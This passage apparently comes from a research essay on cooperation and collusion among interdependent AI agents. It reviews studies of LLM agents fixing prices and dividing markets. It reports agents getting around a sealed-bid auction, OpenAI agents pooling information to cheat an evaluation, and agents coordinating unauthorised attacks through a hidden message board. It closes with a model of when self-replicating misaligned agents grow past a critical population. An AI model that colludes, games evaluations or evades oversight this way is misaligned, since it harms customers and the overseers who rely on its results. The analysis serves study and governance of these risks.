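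The threshold also depends on when agents can draw on the reserve. If a neutral party released it only after a genuine outage, an agent that had lost its partner by cheating would get nothing from it, and the threshold would stay at 0.33. The neutral party would need a way to tell whether a supplier was unable or unwilling to deliver, because a meter can confirm only that energy has stopped flowing.

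## When does cooperation between dependent agents become collusion?

Asking who else an agreement between two agents harms helps to tell whether it is collusion. Agreements between agents whose goods complement each other can benefit their customers, while similar agreements between competitors usually hurt customers.

### Complements and rivals

Suppose customers need one unit of energy and one unit of data for each forecast, and neither unit is any use to them alone. The energy agent is the only seller of energy, and the data agent is the only seller of data. To keep the sums simple, neither good costs anything to produce. Sales depend on the combined price:

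forecasts sold = 12 − (energy price + data price)

If the data agent charges 4, the energy agent's revenue is its price × (8 − its price), which is highest at a price of 4. The data agent faces the same choice, so each charges 4. Customers pay 8 per forecast and buy 4 forecasts, and each agent earns 16.

If the agents set their prices together, they maximise the combined price × (12 − the combined price), which is highest at a combined price of 6. Customers then pay less and buy 6 forecasts, and the agents each earn more, at 18. An energy agent that sets its price alone charges too much because it ignores the data agent's loss when a higher energy price drives customers away.

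The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published this result in 1838, using the example of copper and zinc, which brass makers need together.

Now suppose the two agents are rivals, each selling complete forecasts. Customers buy from whichever is cheaper, so the agents undercut each other until the price reaches 0. If they agree not to compete, they can charge 6. In the table, the customers' gain is what the forecasts are worth to them minus what they pay.

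| | Price of a forecast | Forecasts sold | Sellers' total profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, separate prices | 8 | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| Complements, joint price | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 |
| Rivals, competing | 0 | 12 | 0 | 72 |
| Rivals, joint price | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 |

Both agreements lead to a price of 6, so judging whether either is harmful requires comparing that price with what customers would have paid without the agreement.

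Agreements between suppliers of complementary goods can still be harmful. If several data agents compete, the price of data falls to 0 and the energy agent charges 6 by itself, so joint pricing can no longer benefit customers. If the energy agent then promised one data agent to refuse power to the others, it would end the competition that had kept data cheap.

### How competing agents set prices

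Collusion is explicit when competitors make an agreement. It is tacit when they reach a similar result by watching and responding to each other.

Anthropic observed explicit collusion in a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. One agent argued that a price war "just burns everyone's margin".

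When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Identical prices are weak evidence of collusion by themselves, since competition also pushes sellers of the same product towards one price. Anthropic does not report how far the price stayed above the wholesale price, which would help distinguish collusion from competition.

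These agents were competitors and did not supply each other. If one had disappeared, the others would have earned more. They needed only restraint from each other, like agents fishing from the same lake. Their collusion therefore shows how rivals behave when they can coordinate, but not how dependence affects behavior.

Similar behavior appears in auctions. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes games with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat channel, which sellers used to agree on minimum prices and take turns winning. A separate model scored the logs for illegal conduct, and the share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

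Some of these games blocked messages between agents in the same role, so sellers could write only to buyers. A few sellers then teamed up with a buyer. One seller, run by Claude Opus 4, repeatedly arranged to ask for 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that the trade went through at 52. These experiments come closest here to collusion between agents that need each other, because a seller earns nothing without a buyer.

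It is less clear that these pairs did harm. Buyers and sellers normally agree on prices, although here they got around an auction that was supposed to keep bids secret. One DeepSeek seller used such a deal to undercut its rivals' minimum prices, which is a form of competition.

Sellers that try to collude do not always profit from it. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market with five sellers and five buyers. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. When the sellers could message each other, the average sale price rose from $87.71 to $90.52, but their total profit fell from $613 to $451. The figures imply that they sold far fewer lots. However, profits varied so much between runs that the fall could be due to chance.

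Instructions had a larger effect on prices. In one version, a message from the sellers' chief executive reminded them that buyers needed their materials and threatened to decommission any seller without healthy profit margins. The average price rose to $96.26. A warning that a regulator was monitoring their messages lowered the price to $86.24, but it made almost no difference when sellers had also received the chief executive's message. Because the chief executive's message mentioned the buyers' need and also threatened the sellers, it is impossible to say which raised prices.

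Tests without direct messages have produced conflicting results. In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues repeated a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 agents had kept prices high, but used two newer models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and ran 3,000 rounds instead of 300. Prices fell to the competitive level, though in some GPT-4o runs they had not reached it by the end. Bagaria and colleagues suggest that more advanced models are less likely to keep prices high, but they ran each model only eight times, and Anthropic's results make their suggestion doubtful.

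How a company sets up its agents may explain some of the disagreement. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested markets in which the cheaper seller wins every customer. Agents that chose a new price each round, after seeing the full record of both sellers' prices, could keep prices high. Other agents worked from a summary of their own profits and only occasionally updated a list of possible prices and how often to use each. When these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level.

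When Bichler and colleagues put different kinds of agent in the same market, one sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it. Both still charged more than their costs. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Agents could produce this pattern without an agreement.

Training also affects whether agents collude. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes Claude forming illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

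### When specialisation is collusion

Competitors can also avoid competing by dividing up the products. The result may look just like an efficient division of labour.

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, gave an early demonstration. Two firms, both run by the same language model, decided how much of products A and B to make. The first firm could make A for 40 per unit and B for 50, and the second had the opposite costs. The price of each product depended on the two firms' total output:

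price = 100 − (total output ÷ 2)

The firms could not communicate. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each became the only seller of the product it could make more cheaply. Customers gained only 73% as much as they would have if the firms had competed in both markets. Lin and colleagues also observed market division when the firms' costs differed by only 1 and when the costs were equal.

Specialisation can benefit customers, so looking at who makes what isn't enough to identify collusion. The table compares three possible outcomes, with values calculated from the formula and rounded.

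| What the firms do | Output of each product | Price | Customers' gain per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete in both products | 73 | 63 | 1,344 |
| Specialise and restrict output | 60 | 70 | 900 |
| Specialise and charge no more than the other firm's cost | 100 | 50 | 2,500 |

The division of labour is the same whether the specialists charge 70 or 50. Customers benefit from the lower production costs when the price is 50, but at 70 they would have been better off if the firms had never specialised.

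One way to tell cooperation from collusion is to compare the market price with the competitive price. Another is to ask why each firm stays out of the other's market. If product A sells for 50 and would cost the second firm 50 per unit to make, that firm has no reason to make it. If A sells for 70, the second firm could make 20 units, which would push the price down to 60, and still earn a profit of 200 in that round. A firm that keeps passing up this opportunity may be avoiding retaliation. Lin and colleagues found that firms did not return to a market they had left, which fits this explanation.

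Another warning sign is when two firms specialise despite having equal costs. In this model, they save nothing by specialising, so efficiency cannot explain why they do it. Real firms might still save on equipment or get better with practice.

By the same reasoning, agents that cannot make each other's goods are not colluding merely by staying out of each other's markets. An energy agent with no access to wind readings, for example, could not compete with its partner in selling them. It could still harm customers by restricting its own output or refusing to supply a competitor of its partner.

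A later test illustrates how easily people can confuse specialisation with collusion. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) ran a similar market with Google's Gemini in charge of both firms. The firms split the products completely after two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but took five rounds to reach a partial split when it was about dominating the competition. Jain and Kiran treat the faster split as faster collusion, but they report neither prices nor the effect on customers, so the agents may instead have found an efficient arrangement, as instructed.

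Real markets are also more complicated than these simulations. Lee and colleagues point out that such studies often have only two agents and fixed rules of interaction.

### Tacit collusion in electricity markets

Real energy markets are especially open to tacit collusion. *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff paper from the Australian Energy Market Commission, gives several reasons. One unit of electricity is as good as another, power stations are expensive to build, and customers barely cut their use when prices rise. In Australia's National Electricity Market, companies also compete every five minutes and see a lot of published information, so they can easily notice and punish a competitor that lowers its price.

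Algorithms are common among energy traders elsewhere too. The Dutch competition regulator, ACM, reports in *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly* that the use of algorithms keeps growing.

High profits do not prove tacit collusion, because they can have other causes. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, therefore look for further evidence. They trained agents for four power stations by reinforcement learning in a simulated grid, and then applied three tests:

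- They made one agent pursue short-term profit. If the others lower their bids for a while and later raise them again, they appear to be punishing the agent and then forgiving it.
- They retrained the agents with little memory and little concern for the future. If prices fall, the high prices probably depended on repeated dealings.
- They let the agents take turns switching to whatever bid was most profitable at that moment. If the first to switch gain at first but later earn less than before, they had been doing better by holding back.

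The second test lowers δ, the weight agents give the next round. A low δ makes agents cheat their trading partners, but when agents collude, it makes them cheat each other, which is good for customers. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou found signs of tacit collusion in some high-profit outcomes but no clear signs in others, although nobody had told the agents to collude.

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) provides evidence from a real market by studying large batteries in Australia, which store electricity and sell it when prices are high. Their owners compete, but many use the same companies' software to choose their bids. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known.

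Eschenbaum calculated what would have happened if a battery had offered more electricity at a lower price during the evening peak. In many cases, its owner would have earned more, but the lower price would have reduced the profits of other companies' batteries that used the same software. The bids made sense only if the software gave those profits almost as much weight as the owner's.

This effect appeared only when one provider controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity bidding close to the market price. It did not appear when Eschenbaum swapped the batteries that shared a provider for similar ones that used other software. The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year, based on the batteries operating in 2025.

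The battery owners all relied on the same supplier of bidding decisions, although the batteries did not need anything from each other. A data agent that sells forecasts to many competing energy agents would be in a similar position to that supplier. It could align their prices even if they never communicated with each other.

Publishing more information made the batteries' bids more alike. A reform in July 2025 revealed how much energy the batteries in each region were storing and each battery's level from the previous day. Batteries became better at charging when electricity was plentiful and selling when it was scarce, but those that shared a provider also coordinated more closely.

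In a working paper, the AEMC had warned against publishing information that could reveal a competitor's ability to store electricity. The paper dates from July 2024, but the commission did not publish it until September 2025 (McArdle, 2025, *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper 'Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion'*). By then, the reform was already in force.

The CMA's *AI and collusion frontiers opportunities and challenges* (2026) explains that Britain's competition authority may be able to fix collusion problems involving AI through a market investigation, without proving that businesses reached an understanding.

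### Would dependence help or hinder a cartel?

None of these studies varied how much the colluding agents needed one another. Ng and Shen's 18 traders did need each other's goods, but they had no outside customers to overcharge. The effect of mutual dependence on collusion is therefore untested, though in theory, it could increase or reduce collusion.

Dependence could help a cartel by giving its members another way to punish members that cheat. Suppose the energy agent and the data agent both sell forecasts to the public and have agreed to charge 6. Each earns 18 per round. An agent that slightly undercuts its partner earns almost 36 in that round, but the price then drops to 0 permanently. An agent does better by keeping to the agreement if δ is at least 1/2.

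Now suppose that the agents also supply each other through a mediator, and that this trade is worth v per round to each. If an agent that breaks the price agreement also loses the trade in every later round, the condition becomes:

δ ≥ 18/(36 + v)

The threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when v is 18. So the dependence that keeps two agents honest with each other can also help them cheat their customers.

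As before, the threat is less believable because the agent that carries it out also gives up v. It is more believable when dependence is one-sided. An energy agent with many other customers could force a data agent into a cartel by threatening to cut off its power, because the energy agent would lose little by doing so.

Dependence could also hinder a cartel, because agents that need a good want it to be cheap. In the earlier case where customers must buy both energy and data, the energy agent charges 6 and earns 36 if the data agents compete and charge 0. If the data agents form a cartel, both goods sell for 4 and the energy agent earns only 16. The energy agent therefore has a strong reason to help a new data agent enter the market or to report the cartel.

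Agents that supply different goods may also find it harder to share the proceeds of collusion. For example, the data agent might earn an extra 8 if the energy agent stopped supplying a cheaper forecaster, but the energy agent would lose 5 in sales. The energy agent would agree only if the data agent made it a side payment of more than 5, and agents in Emergence World rarely completed such deals.

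Researchers could test these predictions by repeating Anthropic's pricing game with sellers that each produce an input the others need. They could then compare prices with those in the original game.

### Collusion that breaks the rules

Agents can collude on things other than prices. Anderson describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents pooled information to cheat on an evaluation they were supposed to work on independently. Each agent may have benefited, but they broke the rules and made the evaluation less useful to the people relying on it.

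According to Anderson, the agents seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck on the task. If so, their need for information gave them a reason to cooperate, though not in a way that anyone wanted. In the hidden-profile tests, by contrast, groups often failed to share the facts they needed for a legitimate task.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, present a method for detecting collusion inside teams that are meant to cooperate. They use tasks with a clear common goal, such as scheduling meetings or allocating hospital resources. For each agent, they calculate its "regret", which is how much better it could have done by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. They then compare the suspected colluders with everybody else:

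coalition advantage = average regret of outsiders − average regret of coalition members

If outsiders fall short of their best result by 0.3 on average and members by 0.1, the members' advantage is 0.2. A positive advantage means that outsiders fell further short of their best result, on average, than members did, but it does not prove collusion.

In their main test, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they use it against the others. The pair's advantage rose for 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence of collusion, because random variation alone would raise it for about half of them. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their combined reward, the advantage rose for 15 models.

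Some agents sent messages planning to collude but then acted harmlessly. Others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious, so an auditor needs to check both messages and actions.

The hospital task provides the best evidence about dependence. Departments rely on an agent called the provisioner, which controls shared resources. When Nakamura and colleagues instructed some agents to collude, coalitions that included the provisioner were much more successful. In one version, colluders had to benefit themselves without reducing the hospital's overall performance. Members of coalitions with the provisioner averaged at most 0.08 in regret, compared with 0.2 to 0.32 for coalitions made up only of departments.

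The hospital as a whole did about as well as it did without collusion, so a manager who looked only at overall performance would have missed the problem. An agent that supplies many others therefore deserves closer monitoring than most. In this case, though, the dependence was one-sided and the agents were following instructions to collude.

Nakamura and colleagues found that reading agents' private messages and checking their claims each reduced collusion. But their method requires a precise definition of the team's goal and an auditor who knows which agents to suspect.

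### Fines and written bans

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent market division with a "governance graph", a public set of rules that specifies the legal states an agent can be in and what moves it between them. An agent starts as active and can receive a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. It can return to good standing by changing its behaviour. One program looks for suspicious patterns in the market, and another applies the penalties.

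A penalty deters self-interested agents if:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

In Lin and colleagues' market, for example, a firm earns about 1,444 per round by competing and 1,800 by taking one product and restricting output. The extra profit is 356, so if the chance of a penalty is 50%, the penalty has to be at least 712 to offset that gain on average.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated that market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including pairs of different models. They ran each version 90 times. The table shows how often the firms reached the most severe level of market division.

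| Version | Runs with severe market division |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Written ban on collusion in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 5.6% |

The written ban had little overall effect on market division, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with the ban than without it. The governance graph reduced division for every model and pair. Under it, agents were fined 427 times but suspended from the market only 12 times.

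However, the study penalised the agents and judged the results using similar measures, based largely on how specialised the firms were and how much of each market one firm controlled. Agents could therefore have learned to make some of both products while still keeping prices high. Total profits fell from about 79,800 to 66,800, but the fall reflects fines as well as any increase in competition. The main results do not include the effect on customers.

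The same rules would work badly for agents that depend on each other. An agent could recover from a penalty only if market concentration fell to 0.65 or below, on a scale where 1 means a single seller. If only one agent can produce energy, the energy market always scores 1, however low the price. To govern such agents, the program would have to monitor their prices and whom they refuse to supply.

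## Does dependence give agents a lasting reason to cooperate?

Suppose the energy agent gets its own weather station and no longer needs the data agent's readings. If it was supplying energy only to get readings in return, it now has no reason to continue. If it has come to value the data agent's welfare for its own sake, it may keep helping.

Cooperation is instrumental when an agent helps because it expects something in return, and valued when the partner's welfare is itself one of the agent's goals. The model of repeated exchange covers only instrumental cooperation. It gives good reason to think that dependence can make cooperation worthwhile for an agent, but leaves open whether agents that depend on each other can learn to value each other.

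### Organic alignment

Softmax, the company behind Cogs vs Clips, believes that dependence can give agents a lasting reason to cooperate. According to its *Align to flourish*, individuals in mutually dependent groups can come to share the goal of making the whole group flourish, which Softmax calls organic alignment. Its main example is the body. Muscle cells and liver cells do different jobs that support each other, but at a deeper level they share the goal of keeping the organism healthy, and together they form a new individual. In *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup focused on organic alignment*, co-founder Emmett Shear adds that the members keep their own identities while finding a role in the greater whole.

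Softmax's *research that inspires us* describes basic interdependence through trade as the "seed of care", which can grow into full alignment.

Training could make an agent care about a partner it trades with. An agent that depends on its partner earns more reward when the partner is well supplied. It could calculate each time how the partner's condition will affect its own future, but this is slow and easy to get wrong. Treating the partner's welfare as a goal leads to almost the same actions with less calculation, so training might produce that simpler rule. The agent would then also help when a careful calculation would show that helping was against its own interest.

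*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) suggests a related reason to cooperate for agents that are vulnerable and plan far ahead. As such an agent tries to influence more of its surroundings, the welfare of others starts to matter to its own survival. At first their welfare matters as a means to survive, and later it may become part of what the agent is trying to preserve. The paper acknowledges that giving agents a drive for self-preservation is risky.

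If organic alignment worked, it would have a large advantage over control by rules or by a person in charge. Softmax argues that such control fails when the rules or the person are wrong, and that this becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter. An agent that valued its partners would need less supervision.

The evidence so far is thin. *Alignment first, intelligence later*, by a researcher who has received funding from Softmax, reports that Softmax's simulated agents tend to discover stable roles. But agents can settle into roles for many reasons. The language-model agents that Ji and colleagues studied did so even when they all had balanced skills.

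### Objections and replies

One objection is that the cooperation may be purely instrumental. *Artificial Id* (2026) argues that persistent agents may keep cooperating as long as it improves their outcomes, but that the same design could support concealment or deception if those had better consequences for the agents.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), researchers first trained an agent against a partner that adapted during play. The agent learned to extort the partner, forcing it to cooperate on unfair terms. When the researchers trained two such agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating. Someone who saw only the final behaviour might have taken it for goodwill.

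A longer shared history does not necessarily make agents care about each other either. *Coopshift* (2026) compared seven families of language models at different stages of training. When shown 40 past rounds instead of two, models trained on demonstrations cooperated about 8 percentage points less, and those also trained on preferences or rewards cooperated about 11 points less. A defender of organic alignment could reply that these models did not need each other's goods, and that reading a record is different from learning through years of trade.

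Another objection is that dependence may not last. As an agent gets better at supplying itself, it has less reason to stay honest, so it would have to start caring about its partner before it stopped needing that partner. The reply is that a real goal can last after the conditions that produced it end, as when adults look after parents they no longer need. But an agent that keeps learning after the dependence ends will get more reward by keeping its energy, so further training could remove whatever care it had.

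The analogy with cells is also weaker than it looks, because the cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg and have nearly identical genes. A liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, so its genes can spread only if the whole body reproduces. The energy agent and the data agent may run on different models and have different owners, and someone could copy one and delete the other. *The selfish machine* argues that natural selection produces altruism only under certain conditions, such as kinship or reciprocity, and otherwise favours ruthless competition. Even cells sometimes multiply in ways that harm the body, as in cancer.

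Developers could recreate some of what holds cells together by running every agent on the same model and keeping or discarding whole groups according to their joint results. No agent could then outlast its group by exploiting it. However, any loyalty that emerged might come from the shared model or the group selection rather than from dependence, and it might extend only to copies of that model. Agents that trade on behalf of different owners would not share a model or be selected as a group.

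### Telling the motives apart

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) developed ways to infer an agent's motives from its choices. They point to a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents appeared to give up some of their own chances of success to help the group. The agents might have valued the group's success or expected similar agents to advance their own goals.

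The method is to change one possible reason for helping at a time. For instance, if an agent helps less when its partner will never find out, it was probably hoping for something in return.

Perrault and Wilder tried this in a simulated world where each model pays 10 credits per round for computing and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. In one round, a model has 9 credits and can choose between two packages of work. The first pays it 1 credit, which is just enough to survive, and pays the other model nothing. The second pays it nothing and the other model 100 credits, so it shuts down if it chooses that package.

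Claude Fable 5.1 valued almost any partner's credits as highly as its own, and let itself shut down to keep its partner running. The main exception was a partner that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let that partner shut down. Making Fable's choices public had little effect on them, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation was mostly not instrumental.

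GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed motives. It gave others more when future partners could see its record, which suggests that reputation was part of its motive. But it also often accepted shutdown to give 10,000 extra credits to its "continuation", and almost never did so for its "fork". The prompts described both as having an exact copy of its context, so the word used should not have changed what it could expect in return. GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol.

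None of these models had depended on other agents during training, and the partner had nothing to supply in return. Fable's behaviour therefore suggests that a model can act as if it values others without having needed them, but leaves open whether dependence would add anything. Perrault and Wilder also warn that changes in wording can alter the results dramatically.

The last round of a repeated game provides a simpler test, because an agent can no longer gain from staying on good terms. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models. Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. The newest Google models cooperated in earlier rounds but always defected in the last, when they could no longer be punished. An observer who saw only the earlier rounds might have thought that both groups had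 the same motives.

### Taking the dependence away

To test whether cooperation outlasts dependence, researchers could train energy and data agents together until they traded reliably. They could then give the energy agent its own source of data, make sure it knew that it no longer needed the data agent, and see whether it kept supplying energy. The data agent would still need the energy but could neither repay nor punish the energy agent.

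The change must come without warning. If training had included such endings, the agents would have learned how to behave in them, and the test would measure the effect of that training. The researchers should also stop all learning when the change comes, at least at first, so that new rewards cannot alter the agents' behaviour.

An agent might keep delivering energy out of habit, so the researchers would need to test further variations. In one, the data agent would already have plenty of energy. In another, it would need a kind of help that the energy agent had never given.

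| Energy agent's motive | Partner still needs energy | Partner has plenty | Partner needs unfamiliar help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting something back | Stops | Stops | Does not help |
| Habit | Continues | Continues | Does not help |
| Valuing the partner's welfare | Continues | Stops | Helps |

The test also needs a comparison group of agents that went through the same training but didn't need each other. A model like Fable might help from the start, so only the difference between the groups would show what dependence added.

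No published study appears to have run this test. The closest is an early experiment in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), which removed outside incentives instead of dependence. A "planning agent" rewarded or punished two simple learning agents until they cooperated. After 4,000 rounds, the researchers switched off the planning agent and let the other two play and learn for another 4,000.

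| Game | Both cooperate, with incentives | Both cooperate, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 99.1% | 99.6% |

When its partner cooperates, an agent does best by cooperating in a stag hunt but gains by defecting in the other two games. Cooperation therefore lasted only where it was still in the agent's interest, which fits the instrumental view. But a language model might behave differently, because each of these learners consisted of a single adjustable number, its tendency to cooperate, and could not represent its partner's welfare.

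Zhang and Shang's agents hardly ever gave energy when running out had no consequences, but those agents had never depended on each other.

### Agents that value the group directly

Designers who want agents to value each other need not wait for dependence to produce that result. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, studied "prosocial" agents, which aim to maximise:

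own payoff + λ × total payoff of everyone involved

A self-interested agent has a λ of 0. In the model of repeated exchange, delivering a unit lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 but raises the total by 2, so the energy agent delivers if λ is at least 1/2. With a λ that high, it delivers even in a single exchange with a partner it doesn't need.

A smaller λ still makes incentives work better. In repeated exchange, the threshold for honesty becomes:

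δ ≥ (1 − 2λ)/(3 + 2λ)

When agents care a little about each other (λ = 1/4), the prospect of future trade they need to stay honest falls from 1/3 to 1/7.

Huang and colleagues argue that prosocial agents can succeed where contracts cannot. A contract can pay the data agent for delivering readings, but not for checking the sensors carefully if nobody can observe the checking. They prove that when a contract's terms cannot differ between situations that call for different actions, self-interested agents lose some of the possible gains. The proof assumes that in some situations, no available contract makes the best joint outcome serve the agents' own interests, so the conclusion follows almost directly. The result's importance depends on how common such situations are, and the difficulty of checking data suggests that they are common.

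The experiments used a prisoner's dilemma in which agents also chose how much effort to put in. Contracts could depend on whether an agent cooperated but not on its effort. The table gives the average efficiency score for five models, where 100 is the best possible result for the group.

| Instruction to agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
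| Neither instruction | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5 | 100 | 99.9 |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents mostly cooperated as required but skimped on effort. In a related fishing simulation, selfish agents also tried to get around the rules by exceeding an enforced catch limit in 28% of rounds.

The high scores in the last row are unsurprising, since the researchers told those agents to pursue the group's payoff. The middle row is more informative because those agents were not told whose payoff mattered, yet an agreement that nobody enforced raised the score from 9 to 89. So the models did not need to be fully prosocial to do well, although four of the five behaved as if λ was close to zero when they had neither a contract nor a prosocial instruction.

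Dependence could help protect prosocial agents from exploitation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can exploit a prosocial group and even cause it to collapse. If the selfish agent needed the others' goods, they could cut it off in response. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* also points out that prosocial prompts and training help only when model providers and users adopt them. An owner may not want an agent that gives up 1 so that a stranger's agent can gain 3.

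The outcome also depends on whose welfare the agents value. In the earlier market with two rival forecast sellers, sellers that cared only about their combined profit would charge 6 instead of 0, even though customers would lose more than the sellers gained. So agents that value each other but not their customers may collude more readily than selfish ones.

### If agents need people less

Softmax wants organic alignment to eventually include people, and a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025) describes Shear's aim as AI that genuinely cares about humans. However, agents that get their energy and data from each other may have little need for people. By Emerson's definition, people's power over agents equals the agents' dependence on people, so people lose some of that power with each supply that agents can get from one another instead. Perrault and Wilder mention the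 prospect of "self-sovereign" agents, which pay for their own computing and take no direction from humans.

A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later* similarly worries that organically aligned AIs might come to see people as parasites on the group instead of useful members. If agents come to care about others because they need them, as Softmax proposes, they are least likely to care about those they no longer need.

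The danger is greater if agents can also increase their own numbers. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modelled a population of misaligned agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. If each of N agents works alone, has a chance q of success per attempt, and adds κ agents on average when it succeeds, while a share μ of agents shuts down in the same period, then:

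change in population = N × (κq − μ)

The population grows if κq is greater than μ, regardless of how many agents there are. Now suppose that all the agents work together on one attempt, which adds κ agents for each existing one if it succeeds. The chance of success, p(N), rises with the size of the group:

change in population = N × (κp(N) − μ)

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N₀/N)^β

Here p₀ is the chance of success for a tested group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much collaboration helps. The population grows only once p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which happens above a critical size:

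critical size = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to grow. With β at 0.035, the critical size is about 463. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that 500 would be safe.

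The critical size of 463 is only an illustration, because it is very sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for this task. Halving β raises the critical size to about 13,400, and doubling β lowers it to about 86. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published tests of groups on cybersecurity-related tasks have used at most 16 agents.

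The model also assumes that useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents, but Anthropic's swarms generally merged a smaller fraction of their work as they grew. It further assumes that agents never run out of computers to break into, that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones, and that a success adds more agents when the group is larger. If each success added a fixed number instead, losses would eventually match gains and growth would stop.

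Agents in this model benefit from having many other agents around, not from the particular goods each one supplies. Removing one of 500 agents would hardly affect the rest, so the model does not describe complementary production. It is still useful for thinking about supply, because κ depends on how much computing agents can obtain. If κ is no greater than μ, the population cannot grow at any size. People who control the energy supply can keep κ low, but they lose that control if agents can supply one another. Shutting agents down faster also makes growth harder. In the example, raising the loss rate by half would increase the critical size from 463 to about 21,000.

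Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of deployed agents gradually, in controlled environments, and estimating the critical size again for each new generation of models.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes limiting what agents can trade with the outside world. It describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another, and defines the sandbox's "permeability" as how much events inside and outside can affect each other. For example, the energy and data agents might pay each other in credits that buy processor time only inside the sandbox, while people approve any purchase of outside computing. The agents could then depend on each other while still depending on people.

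A completely sealed economy would have little value, because its forecasts could never reach a client. People also have to set the limits in advance, since agents can make thousands of decisions before anyone can review one. Agents may still find ways around those limits. Crawley and Tanaka describe how, in the Hugging Face incident, agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems and used it to coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems.
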